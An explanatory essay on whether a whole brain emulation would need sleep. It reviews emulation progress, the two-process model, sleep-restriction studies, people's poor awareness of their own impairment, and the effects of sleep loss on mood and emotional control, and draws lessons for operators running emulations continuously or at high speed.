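# Sleep loss and continuous operation in fast-running emulated minds

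## What would it mean for an emulated mind to run without sleep?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, and so behaves like that brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, the operator could run the emulation faster than a biological brain, pause it, copy it, or restart it from a saved state (a stored copy of the whole emulation at one moment). Nobody can do these things with a living person, and people have to sleep for about a third of their lives. Their alertness, mood and judgement suffer when they don't.

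Nobody can yet directly test whether an emulated human brain would need sleep, or what would happen if its operator ran it without any. Any answer has to combine evidence from sleep-deprived humans and animals with an assumption about which parts of the biology the emulation reproduces.

### Emulation and imitation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the usual definition of emulation, which goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In this usage, a simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. The report's example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves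 out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

A chatbot can write "I am exhausted" without anything inside it having tired. In an emulation, tiredness would come from the same build-up that causes it in the person, and it could slow reactions and impair judgement even if the emulation never complained.

Good behaviour on a test does not show which kind of model one has. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his co-workers connected a roundworm's neural wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, though the wiring came from an animal with no legs. Similarly, an emulation that passes for its original during an afternoon of conversation might still behave quite differently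 from the original on its first night.

The term "digital twin" further blurs the distinction between simulation and emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such a model might predict brain signals well, but it would still be a simulation in the sense above, because it would learn patterns from many people's scans instead of reproducing the mechanism of one brain.

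### How far the field has come

Building an emulation takes recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a computer model that combines them. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. When they wrote in September 2025, nobody had recorded that share of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The nearest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The recordings lasted only minutes to hours, which is a particular problem for modeling sleep. A model fitted to a short waking recording has little data to determine how it should behave after sixteen hours awake.

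Mapping has moved faster. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete wiring map, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and Januszewski and Jain call modelling them "out of reach" for now. The largest human sample in the 2025 report was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

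A brain's wiring map, or connectome, also lacks much of the information needed to emulate the brain. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) notes that it omits the exact strength of each synapse (the junction between two neurons), the synapse's delay, and the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers guess these values, fit them, or take them from the literature.

The best-known attempt to run such a map is Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons steering a virtual fly. The company's chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputes this, arguing that the virtual body already contained controllers for walking and grooming, so a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same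 video. In its own, more modest account, Eon concedes that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing". The virtual fly therefore has very little that could tire, and its stamina is no evidence about an emulation that included those features.

No one has yet emulated a human brain, though some simulated networks match its size. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in Shanghai that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so simulating about five minutes of biological time took about ten hours. A German group at Jülich has since run a network that matches the human cortex in number of neurons and connections. In *Scientists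 Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny's objection that simulations the size of a brain are not "simulations of the brain". The Asimov Press essay puts the first human emulation a few decades away.

### Why anyone would want one that never stops

Part of the interest in emulation comes from worries about advanced AI. Many researchers fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, will arrive before anyone knows how to align it, or make it reliably act on the values its makers intended. An emulated person would be software that already has human values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to ask whether the technology could come soon enough to help. The organisers said the strategy depends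 on three conditions: AGI is not very close, a concerted effort could speed emulation up a great deal, and that effort would not create new dangers. If the Asimov Press estimate is right, the first condition looks hard to meet.

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on work with Carl Shulman, treated a world with emulations as an unstable stage on the way to AGI that might still help people build AGI safely. Emulated researchers could do years of careful work in months, or check the output of AI systems too fast for biological people to follow.

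The main objection is that humans are not safe to begin with. *3. Uploading* argues that even the best human upload would fall short of real alignment because people look after their own interests, and that the laws that restrain ordinary people were never meant for anyone with superhuman abilities. Another worry is that an unfinished emulation project might give AI developers useful brain algorithms long before it produced a trustworthy person.

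If the hopeful side is right, though, the whole case for trusting an emulation is that it keeps the character and judgement of a known, carefully chosen person. Sleep loss could undermine both even in a perfect copy, just as three days awake could undermine them in the conscientious scientist who was copied.

Operators would have reasons to take that risk. A sleeping emulation occupies hardware and produces nothing that its operator can see. If it sleeps eight hours in every twenty-four, abolishing sleep raises its working time by half without using more computing. Running copies in shifts would keep one working at all times, but each sleeping copy would still need a machine. Operators may also worry that sleep would leave a fast AI system unmonitored or let a rival project get ahead.

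### A normal night

Sleep is a sequence of different brain states. A healthy adult first passes through light sleep into slow-wave sleep, the deep stage, in which neurons across the cortex fall silent together for a fraction of a second, fire together, and fall silent again. Electrodes on the scalp record this as large, slow waves, and the sleeper is hard to wake. Later the brain moves into REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. Activity in the cortex now looks nearly like that of waking, most vivid dreams occur, and the brainstem blocks almost all movement.

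One cycle through these stages takes around 90 minutes, and a night has four to six cycles. Most slow-wave sleep falls in the first few hours, while REM periods lengthen towards morning. Cutting the night short after four hours therefore preserves most of the slow-wave sleep but loses most of the REM sleep.

Two processes control when sleep happens. Sleep pressure, the drive to sleep, rises during waking and falls during sleep in a pattern that simple equations describe. It rises partly because adenosine, a by-product of the energy that cells use, accumulates in the waking brain. Caffeine keeps people alert by blocking adenosine receptors. The second process is the circadian clock, an internal timer of about 24 hours that sets when sleep and alertness come most easily. Its centre is a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and daylight reaching the eyes keeps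 it synchronised with day and night.

During an ordinary day, the circadian clock counteracts sleep pressure. It promotes wakefulness more strongly through the afternoon and evening as the pressure builds, then more weakly at night, and sleep follows. People who stay up all night often feel worst shortly before dawn and somewhat better by mid-morning, because the clock has started promoting wakefulness again even though their sleep pressure hasn't fallen.

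### Why speed alone causes no sleep loss

A mind running a thousand times faster than normal would wear out a thousand times faster by the wall clock, but at the normal rate by its own clock.

Call the speed-up factor k: the number of hours an emulation lives through for each hour that passes outside. Subjective time, t, is time as the emulation lives it, and outside time, T, is time on an ordinary clock, so t = kT. Let x be the complete state of the emulated brain, including its sleep pressure and the phase of its circadian clock, and let u be everything that reaches it through the senses. The emulation follows some rule

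dx/dt = f(x, u).

Measured in outside time T, the same process is dx/dT = k · f(x, u). The factor k multiplies every rate of change equally, so all the processes keep the same speeds relative to one another, and k drops out of the equation when time is measured subjectively. If the original person grows sleepy after about 16 hours awake, the emulation grows sleepy after about 16 subjective hours, whatever the value of k. With k = 1,000, it grows sleepy 57.6 seconds of outside time after waking, and its full circadian cycle takes 86.4 seconds.

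A slow emulation would also tire according to simulated time. The Fudan model ran at 1/120 of real time (k = 1/120), and at that speed a faithful emulation would take 80 days to get through a 16-hour waking day. Pausing an emulation sets k to zero, so it gets neither more tired nor more rested while it is stopped.

This is algebra and needs no data about sleep, but it assumes that every process has the same k and that the inputs keep pace, so that an emulated day has emulated daylight. It also leaves open whether high speeds are achievable. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Eon's Michael Andregg expects digital minds to run far faster than brains because transistors are billions of times faster than neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the bottleneck is memory and the connections between processors, so transistor speed is a poor guide to the k that emulations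 will reach.

### Where the danger lies

If speed is harmless in itself, the most obvious cause of sleep loss is an operator who doesn't give the emulation time to sleep, perhaps without meaning to. Someone who gives an emulation at k = 1,000 a problem and asks for an answer in ten minutes is asking for almost seven subjective days of work, and may not think about the sleep it would need in that time.

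Engineers might also leave out parts of the biology, and their choices could change how much sleep an emulation needs. An emulation without adenosine, or anything that does its job, might never feel sleepy, even as its synapses kept changing all day with no sleep to regulate them. An emulation with the opposite omission would feel pressure to sleep but lack the mechanisms that relieve it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the slow chemical signalling that, among other things, switches the brain between waking and sleep. They add that nobody knows how much of this kind of detail a faithful emulation needs.

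The outside world can also disrupt an emulation's sleep. At k = 1,000, a colleague who takes ten seconds to reply keeps the emulation waiting for two hours and 47 minutes, and a camera pointed at the real sky would show it about 500 subjective days of light followed by 500 of darkness. The circadian clock did not evolve to handle either. An emulation that lives partly by outside time could end up like a permanent shift worker, sleeping badly because of its circadian clock even when it has plenty of time set aside for sleep.

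### The four options

An operator who understands all this can run an emulation in four ways.

- Normal sleep. The emulation keeps a full night in subjective time, with virtual days to match. This costs about a third of its running time and stays closest to the conditions under which anyone knew and trusted the original person.
- Shortened or partial sleep. The operator trims the night, keeps only some of its stages, or lets parts of the brain rest while others work. The closest human evidence comes from chronic sleep restriction, meaning too little sleep each night over many nights.
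- Continuous waking. The emulation never sleeps. Its operator either accepts the growing deficit or alters the emulation so that it no longer feels one, and removing the feeling may leave the damage where it was. Studies of total sleep deprivation, no sleep at all for one night or longer, are the nearest guide, but they cover days where an operator might want years.
- Reset. The operator ends the run when the emulation tires and starts again from an earlier, rested saved state. Shulman and the economist Robin Hanson have both discussed schemes of this kind. The new run begins fresh, without the fatigue and without anything the emulation learned since the state was saved.

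## How fast does a sleep deficit build up, and can the person tell?

Sleep researchers' standard model of how a sleep deficit grows works well for a night or two without sleep but poorly for weeks of short nights. Over those weeks, people's sense of their own sleepiness also becomes a bad guide to their deficit.

### The two-process model

Alexander Borbély, a sleep researcher in Zurich, published the two-process model in 1982 and a fuller version with Serge Daan and Domien Beersma in 1984. The model uses equations to describe sleep pressure and the circadian clock. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, traces the idea to experiments on rats, whose slow waves were stronger the longer he had kept them awake. His team then kept people awake for 40.5 hours and recorded their sleep with scalp electrodes (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Slow-wave activity, the strength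 of the slow waves in the EEG, fell exponentially through the night. It started higher after the sleepless night than after an ordinary day, but the same time constant fit both declines.

The model puts sleep pressure, S, on a scale from 0 to 1:

Awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) · exp(−t / 18.2)

Asleep: S(t) = S₀ · exp(−t / 4.2)

Here t is the number of hours since the person last woke up or fell asleep, and S₀ is the pressure at that moment. While the person is awake, S rises towards a maximum of 1, closing 63% of the remaining gap every 18.2 hours, so each extra hour awake adds less than the one before. During sleep, S halves about every 2.9 hours, so most of the fall happens in the first few hours of the night.

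In the model, the circadian clock raises and lowers two thresholds over 24 hours. Sleep begins when S reaches the upper threshold and ends when S drops to the lower one. People can stay awake past the upper threshold, but this takes an extra drive to the brain's wake-promoting cells. Skeldon and Dijk (2025) call this drive "wake effort" in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*. They also note that nobody has found anything in the brain that corresponds to the height of the thresholds.

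Skeldon and Dijk still use time constants of 18.2 and 4.2 hours, though these are less certain than their precision suggests. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* traces them to a study of eight healthy people. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews forty years of attempts to check them. When Dijk let people sleep for 12 to 16 hours, slow-wave activity levelled off well above zero, and a curve that allowed for this had a time constant of only 2.4 to 2.6 hours. His nap studies gave time constants of 4.6 to 8.7 hours for the rise during waking, depending on which brain-wave frequency he measured.

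With the usual constants, the model gives definite predictions. On a regular schedule, pressure at bedtime must come back to the same value a day later. For 16 hours awake and 8 asleep, that value, P, satisfies

P = 1 − (1 − P · exp(−8 / 4.2)) · exp(−16 / 18.2),

which gives 0.62 at bedtime and 0.09 on waking. The same calculation works for shorter nights, and a person who simply stays up starts from 0.09 and follows the waking equation.

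| Schedule | Highest sleep pressure |
|---|---|
| 8 hours of sleep every night | 0.62 |
| 6 hours of sleep every night | 0.69 |
| 4 hours of sleep every night | 0.77 |
| 40 hours awake (one night missed) | 0.90 |
| 64 hours awake (two nights missed) | 0.97 |

In the model, someone who switches from eight hours of sleep to four has a sleep pressure of 0.75 at the next bedtime and 0.76 at the one after, then levels off just below 0.77. The model therefore predicts that the hundredth short night is no worse than the third, and that the person stays about as tired as someone who has been awake for 25 hours. Recovery should also be quick, since a single eight-hour night lowers sleep pressure from 0.97 to 0.14, close to the normal morning value.

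For an emulation that reproduces these processes, the hours are subjective, so at k = 1,000 the 64 hours pass in less than four minutes of outside time.

### Two weeks of short nights

Researchers usually measure the effects of sleep loss with the psychomotor vigilance test. A person watches a small display for ten minutes. At random intervals of two to ten seconds, a millisecond counter starts, and the person presses a button to stop it. Any response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse. Some lapses may happen because a patch of cortex has briefly fallen into local sleep. The test is deliberately boring. Practice barely improves the scores, so a decline over days is easy to interpret.

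In 2003 two American laboratories used it to study the effects of sleeping too little for many nights in a row. Earlier studies had disagreed about the harm. Van Dongen et al. (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, pointed out that those reporting little harm had not kept their subjects in the laboratory, so nobody could be sure how much the subjects had slept or whether they had taken caffeine. For their own experiment, they kept 48 healthy adults under constant supervision. Some spent 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and a separate group went three nights without sleep.

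Lapses increased almost linearly over the two weeks in both the 4-hour and 6-hour groups. The paper's abstract combines the groups, equating six hours or less of sleep a night with "up to 2 nights" of total sleep deprivation. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a scheduling company's summary of the paper's results, reports that after 14 nights the 6-hour group had as many lapses as people who had missed one night of sleep, and the 4-hour group had as many as people who had missed two. The two-process model's estimate for the 4-hour group is far too low, at the equivalent of 25 hours awake when their vigilance suggested something closer to 64.

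The other laboratory was at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues gave 66 volunteers with commercial driving licences 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed a night for a week, followed by three nights of 8 hours. The 3-hour group got steadily worse. The 5- and 7-hour groups slowed down at first and then seemed to stabilise at a lower level, though of these two only the 5-hour group had more lapses than before. The researchers estimated that people need about four hours of sleep a night for their performance to stabilise.

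The two experiments' results conflict on whether moderate restriction makes people worse indefinitely or only up to a point. A week may be too short to tell a plateau from a slow decline, and the groups had different amounts of sleep. The plateau fits the two-process model, but the slow recovery doesn't, since all three restricted groups were still responding more slowly than at baseline after three full nights of recovery sleep.

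### What the later models add

Van Dongen and his co-workers added up the hours each person had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Lapses rose almost in proportion to this total, and the same relationship held across all four conditions.

Rough arithmetic shows why counting excess hours awake works. Someone who sleeps four hours a night is awake for 20, which is 4.2 hours too many, or about 58 over 14 days. Someone who misses two nights is awake for 64 hours, an excess of 48. Sleeping six hours a night for 14 days gives an excess of about 30 hours, against 24 for one missed night. Counting lost sleep works much worse, since the four-hour sleepers lost about 56 hours and the people who missed two nights lost only 16.

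In an editorial, the Harvard sleep researcher Charles Czeisler objected that this method treats four hours of sleep as fully resetting the system and no sleep as not resetting it at all, with nothing in between. Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) replied with data from nine more people who had two hours in bed each night. These nine did worse than predicted from the 15.84-hour limit. They also got only 29% as much slow-wave sleep as the longer sleepers, and when Van Dongen and Dinges cut the limit to 29% of its value, or 4.59 hours, the predictions matched the results. They added that this does not prove slow-wave sleep is what matters. A match found by adjusting the limit after seeing the data is also much weaker evidence than a correct prediction made beforehand.

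Excess waking describes the damage but doesn't explain it. The more common approach is to add a second, slower process to the model. Belenky and colleagues had already suggested a factor that changes over days or weeks. After showing that the original model could not predict performance under chronic sleep restriction, McCauley, Kalachev and colleagues (2009) built such a factor into a set of linked equations in *A new mathematical model for the homeostatic effects of sleep loss*.

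In models of this type, the slow process moves the ceiling towards which sleep pressure climbs. If the ceiling is U instead of 1 and nothing else changes, sleep pressure at every point in a regular schedule scales with U. With four hours of sleep a night, it peaks at 0.77 when U is 1. Once U has risen by about 27%, it peaks at 0.97, the level reached after 64 hours awake under the original ceiling. Sleep pressure still adjusts within days, but the level it adjusts to keeps slowly rising.

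The model of McCauley and his co-workers also has a tipping point, which McCauley (2009) describes in his thesis as a critical amount of waking per day. People who stay below it eventually adapt, and their performance settles at a reduced level, but above it impairment escalates from day to day. Belenky's estimate of four hours' sleep would put the critical amount at around 20 hours of waking. The tipping point could partly reconcile the 2003 experiments, because a slow approach to a plateau can look like a straight line for two weeks. It depends on average total waking, so splitting the same amount of sleep into naps would not bring a schedule below the critical amount. But McCauley, Kalachev and colleagues later found, in *Dynamic circadian modulation in a biomathematical model for the effects of sleep*, that sensitivity to sleep loss also depends on when in the circadian cycle the earlier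 sleep took place.

A plausible biological candidate for the slow process is a change in the number of adenosine receptors, which could happen over days, while adenosine itself builds up over hours. *Modeling the adenosine system as a modulator of cognitive performance* (2017) presents a model based on this idea that matched the data about as well as the best purely mathematical models. Its equations are structured differently from those of the other models, though, so a good fit does not show which mechanism is right. An emulation that reproduced the fast build-up of adenosine but kept the number of receptors fixed might show normal sleepiness on the first night but none of the slow decline, which its operator could mistake for resilience.

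### Feeling fine while getting worse

Van Dongen's volunteers felt sleepier after the first short nights, but their ratings then rose only slightly while their lapses kept increasing. People sleeping four hours did not rate themselves significantly sleepier than people sleeping six, although they performed worse. In Soon's summary, ratings on the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale (from "feeling active and vital" to "losing struggle to remain awake") rose by about one point over 14 restricted nights. They rose by more than two points over three days of total sleep deprivation.

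Belenky and colleagues found something similar. Sleepiness ratings in the 5-hour group did not change significantly all week, even though lapses had increased by the sixth day. In the 3-hour group, ratings rose by the second day, a day before the increase in lapses became significant. People evidently notice sleep loss when it is severe or sudden, sometimes before a test picks it up. But once the 3-hour group had slept normally again, their ratings returned to baseline while their lapses remained above it, so relying on how rested these drivers felt would have meant sending them back to work too early.

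These ratings are only indirect evidence about self-knowledge. People use the Stanford scale to rate how sleepy they feel, and a person could feel reasonably alert while knowing that their reactions had slowed. The test display even showed subjects each reaction time for half a second after the button press. Van Dongen and his co-workers concluded that their subjects were "largely unaware" of the growing deficits, but they inferred this from sleepiness ratings. In a direct test, people would estimate their own scores. The 2003 data do establish that the feeling of sleepiness stops tracking performance after a few days of restricted sleep.

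People may judge their own impairment poorly because felt sleepiness follows the fast process, while performance also depends on the slow one. When sleep is restricted, felt sleepiness rises quickly and then nearly levels off, much as the original two-process model predicts for sleep pressure. Slow-wave activity follows the same pattern. Dijk reports that it rises by 15–20% after two to four nights of four hours' sleep, and by only 6% after seven nights of six hours, then stays roughly level while daytime performance continues to fall. If this explanation is right, the poor self-monitoring results from how sleep pressure works, and a faithful emulation would inherit it.

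### Some people cope much better than others

These figures are averages, and people vary a lot. In Soon's summary, the limit on daily waking averages 15.84 hours, with a standard deviation of 3.58 hours between individuals. If the limit follows a bell curve, it is below 12 hours or above 19 for about a third of people.

The differences between people seem to be stable. In *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004) argue that vulnerability to sleep loss is a trait. They describe an earlier experiment that deprived the same people of sleep on two occasions and tested them every hour. The drop in self-rated vigour on the first occasion correlated at 0.95 with the drop on the second. Genes probably account for some of the variation. According to Dijk, a variant of the clock gene PER3 affects how much people's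 thinking declines when they lose sleep.

An emulation would be as vulnerable to sleep loss as its original if it reproduced whatever causes the vulnerability, so it would be well worth testing the volunteer before the scan. Some people on a human night shift cope well and can cover for those who don't, but copies of one person working the same schedule would all tend to weaken at around the same time.

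### How long recovery takes

The answer depends heavily on the measure. Sleep stages recover fastest. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* (2025) found that they were back to normal in young adults after one or two eight-hour nights.

Waking performance takes longer to recover and recovers unevenly. Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010), in *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction*, restricted people to four hours in bed for five nights, then gave them one recovery night of 0 to 10 hours. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* (2022), which reviews the experiment, reports that the ability to stay awake and the speed of mental work improved with the length of the recovery night. Vigilance, felt sleepiness and mood did not follow the same pattern. In *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep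 deficiency and recovery periods* (2021), reaction times had returned to normal after a week of recovery, but accuracy had only partly recovered and the EEG measures had not recovered.

Nobody knows reliably how long complete recovery takes, and the time probably differs between people. *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* (2021) notes that there is still no reliable biological marker of how well a person responds to recovery sleep. An emulation that gets one long sleep after two weeks of short nights will therefore probably wake up feeling more recovered than its performance shows.

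### What an emulation's own word would be worth

If a faithful copy has just missed its first night of sleep, its report that it feels fine is some evidence about its sleep deficit, since people usually notice that kind of sleep loss. After two weeks of six-hour nights, the same report is very little evidence. If the operator has removed the feeling of sleepiness, the report is no evidence about the deficit, and the emulation may also be overconfident, as people can be on stimulants. A report of exhaustion deserves more weight than a report of feeling fine, because participants in the 2003 studies mostly erred by feeling better than their scores warranted.

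The easiest outside check is the run log, which records exactly how long the emulation has been awake. The operator can add up the waking time beyond the emulation's daily limit without asking it anything. But people vary so much that the limit has to come from measurements of that particular person, and the calculation assumes that the emulation tires like its original.

A vigilance test would catch some departures from that assumption, but it has to run at the emulation's speed. At k = 1,000, a ten-minute test takes 0.6 seconds of outside time and a lapse is a delay of more than half a millisecond, so ordinary network lag could ruin the result. The scoring should include the slowest responses as well as the average, because *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found that sleep loss affected people's slowest responses far more than their fastest. The best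 comparison is with the same mind when rested, and an operator with a saved rested state could test a copy of it at any time.

Slow-wave activity is the obvious choice for measuring a sleep deficit directly from the simulated brain. In Dijk's figures, it reaches roughly 140% of a person's own baseline in the first sleep after about 40 hours awake. Without that baseline it is nearly useless, because it naturally varies more between people than it changes after a lost night. It would also miss most of the damage from chronic sleep restriction. How quickly the emulation falls asleep is a weak substitute, since Belenky and colleagues found that it separated their groups less reliably than the vigilance test did.

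*A neural signature of sleep deprivation in the human brain* (2026) identifies patterns across the whole brain that distinguish sleep-deprived people in brain scans. One night of recovery sleep only partly reversed these patterns. A similar signature might reveal a deficit that the emulation no longer feels, if the signature also tracked weeks of short sleep and the emulation reproduced the activity behind the scans.

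A vigilance test measures only sustained attention. An emulation could respond to every flash on time and still be more irritable, or worse at weighing risks, than when rested.

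## How does sleep loss weaken control over emotion?

Healthy people who miss a night's sleep become less cheerful and more anxious. Experiments on thousands of people have found these mood changes. The usual explanation is that the front of the brain loses some of its control over the amygdala, a region that responds to threats and other emotionally significant things. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from brain scans of small groups, and a larger project in Stockholm did not find the brain changes that the explanation predicts.

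### The proposed mechanism

When someone in a laboratory sees a photograph of a person with severe burns, the visual parts of the brain identify what is in the picture, and the amygdala responds. It sends signals to regions that direct attention and prepare the body for action, so the viewer's heart may race. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, exchanges signals with the amygdala. It helps to put the picture in context (this is a photograph, and the viewer is safe) and damps the amygdala's response.

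On this account, a night without sleep weakens the damping, so the same picture produces a larger response. An emulation would have the same problem if it reproduced both regions, the connections between them, and whatever effect of long waking weakens the damping.

*The human emotional brain without sleep* (Yoo et al., 2007) provides the best-known evidence. The study showed sleep-deprived and rested people pictures ranging from wicker baskets to tarantulas and burn victims. It measured their responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Scientific American reported that the amygdala was 60% more active in the sleep-deprived group during the more gruesome pictures. In rested people, activity in the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex tended to vary together, but this correlation, called functional connectivity,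 was weaker in the sleep-deprived group.

The 60% figure describes a scanner signal, not how much more upset people felt. Scientific American also reported that more than five times as many neurons were firing, but fMRI cannot count neurons. The scans presumably showed a larger area of tissue responding. The weaker correlation fits a loss of prefrontal control, but it could also appear if drowsiness disturbed both regions separately. *Sleep quality and neural circuit function supporting emotion regulation* calls this experiment the strongest support for the account, but notes that its task did not directly assess emotion regulation.

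*Sleep Debt Elicits Negative Emotional Reaction through Diminished Amygdala-Anterior Cingulate Functional Connectivity* (Motomura, Kitamura and colleagues, 2013) reports a small Japanese experiment in which 14 men spent four hours a night in bed for five days and, on another occasion, eight hours a night. The short nights weakened the connection between the amygdala and the anterior cingulate, a frontal region.

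The same group later tested the reverse in *Recovery from Unrecognized Sleep Loss Accumulated in Daily Life Improved Mood Regulation* (2017). According to *The Amygdala, Sleep Debt, Sleep Deprivation, and the Emotion of Anger*, 15 men slept longer than usual for nine days. Their negative mood and amygdala blood flow fell, and the medial prefrontal cortex appeared to suppress the amygdala more strongly. One night without sleep then returned all these measures to their starting levels.

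If that result holds up, the men had a sleep debt that they hadn't noticed. A volunteer scanned after an ordinary working week might have one too, and a faithful emulation would start with it. An operator who wants a rested saved state should let the volunteer sleep as long as possible for a week or more before the scan. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even though the evidence comes from only 15 men.

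### Losing neutrality

In *Losing neutrality* (2015), Ben Simon, Oren and colleagues found that sleep loss changed how the brain processes neutral images as well as emotional ones. Talma Hendler, who led the research, told Medical Xpress (2015) that her team had expected it to affect only emotional images. She concluded that the sleepless brain is worse at telling what is important. The Society for Neuroscience also reported, in *Lack of Sleep May Impair Ability to Regulate Emotions* (2015), that prefrontal activity fell at the same time.

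This could matter a great deal for an emulation that monitors another system for signs of trouble. If routine events start to seem significant, it may raise false alarms or overlook a real problem among them. Monitoring is very different from looking at pictures in a scanner, so the effect may not carry over, but an operator could check directly. They could mix known routine and known serious events into the emulation's work and test whether it tells them apart as well after a long day as when rested.

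### The Stockholm experiments

The Stockholm Sleepy Brain project tested this explanation on more people. Each participant had a brain scan on two evenings about a month apart, once after a full night's sleep and once after about three hours.

In *Sleep restriction caused impaired emotional regulation without detectable brain activation changes*, Tamm, Nilsonne and colleagues (2019) asked participants to control their emotions deliberately. Before each picture, an arrow showed whether they should strengthen their reaction, weaken it or leave it alone. They then rated their success from 1 to 7. After a night of restricted sleep, young participants rated themselves half a point less successful at weakening their reactions to unpleasant pictures. But in the 38 young people with usable scans, activity did not change significantly in the amygdala or in the prefrontal regions used for deliberate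 control, and neither did connectivity between the amygdala and the rest of the brain.

Even the drop in self-rated success is hard to interpret. Participants also rated themselves about a quarter of a point lower when they only had to look at a neutral picture, so some of the drop probably reflects poorer attention or lower confidence and has little to do with emotion.

In another part of the project, Tamm, Schwarz and colleagues showed happy, angry and neutral faces to young and older people (*A combined fMRI and EMG study of emotional contagion*, 2020). After the short night, participants rated themselves about 4 points less happy on a 100-point scale, but no angrier. In the 69 people whose scans could be compared, the amygdala's extra response to angry faces was slightly but not significantly smaller than after normal sleep, whereas the account predicts a larger one.

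Tamm and colleagues found no significant effect of sleep loss on the amygdala, even when they compared each type of face with periods when no face was on the screen. That comparison avoids a problem with the common method of subtracting the brain's response to neutral pictures from its response to emotional ones. If sleep loss raised both responses, as Ben Simon's finding about neutral images suggests it might, the subtraction would cancel the rise.

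They suggest that their participants, who slept at the end of the night, may have got enough REM sleep to protect them. Their recordings make this doubtful, because REM sleep in the young group fell from 87 minutes to 26, a loss of about 70%, while slow-wave sleep fell by only about 30%. More plausibly, three hours of sleep does less harm than none, and one short night does less than the five in Motomura's experiment. The early results may also have been partly luck, since small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

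Later work supports a general loss of frontal function more firmly than the specific explanation involving the amygdala. A December 2025 review, *Sleep and psychiatric disorders*, cites imaging evidence, including a meta-analysis, that people recruit frontal regions less and frontal connections weaken after a night without sleep. *Natural sleep loss is associated with lower mPFC activity* links ordinary sleep loss to lower medial prefrontal activity when people have to ignore upsetting distractions. *Altered Resting-State Amygdala Functional Connectivity after 36 Hours of Total Sleep Deprivation* reports changes in the amygdala's connections even in people at rest.

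An operator could read an emulation's simulated amygdala at any moment, but on this evidence it would be a poor alarm for weakened emotional control. The Stockholm participants reported less control over their emotions with no visible change in the amygdala, so a normal reading would not show that an emulation's control was intact.

### What happens to mood

The evidence on how people feel is much stronger. *Sleep loss and emotion* (Palmer, Bower and colleagues, 2024) combined 154 experiments with 5,717 healthy participants, excluding brain imaging and using only what people reported. The table gives the results as standardised mean differences. Each is the gap between the average scores of sleep-deprived and rested people, divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

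| What people reported | No sleep | Shortened sleep | Interrupted sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | −0.86 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Negative mood | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.63 | 0.57 | no estimate |
| Unpleasantness of reactions | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.23 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Intensity of reactions | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.36 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.86 means the average person after a sleepless night is in a less positive mood than about 80% of rested people. Part of this effect is tiredness, because one common questionnaire measures positive mood by asking how lively and energetic people feel. Studies using that questionnaire found an effect of −1.14, but the others still found −0.76. Palmer and colleagues also saw signs that some null results had gone unpublished, but correcting for this weakened the overall estimate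 only to −0.78.

Sleep loss lowers positive mood far more than it raises negative mood, which includes anger. Someone who has missed a night of sleep is typically flat and joyless, and only a little more hostile than usual. Participants know whether they have slept, and most people expect to feel bad after a night awake, so expectation may explain some of the effect. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, since it would have to affect good moods much more strongly than bad ones.

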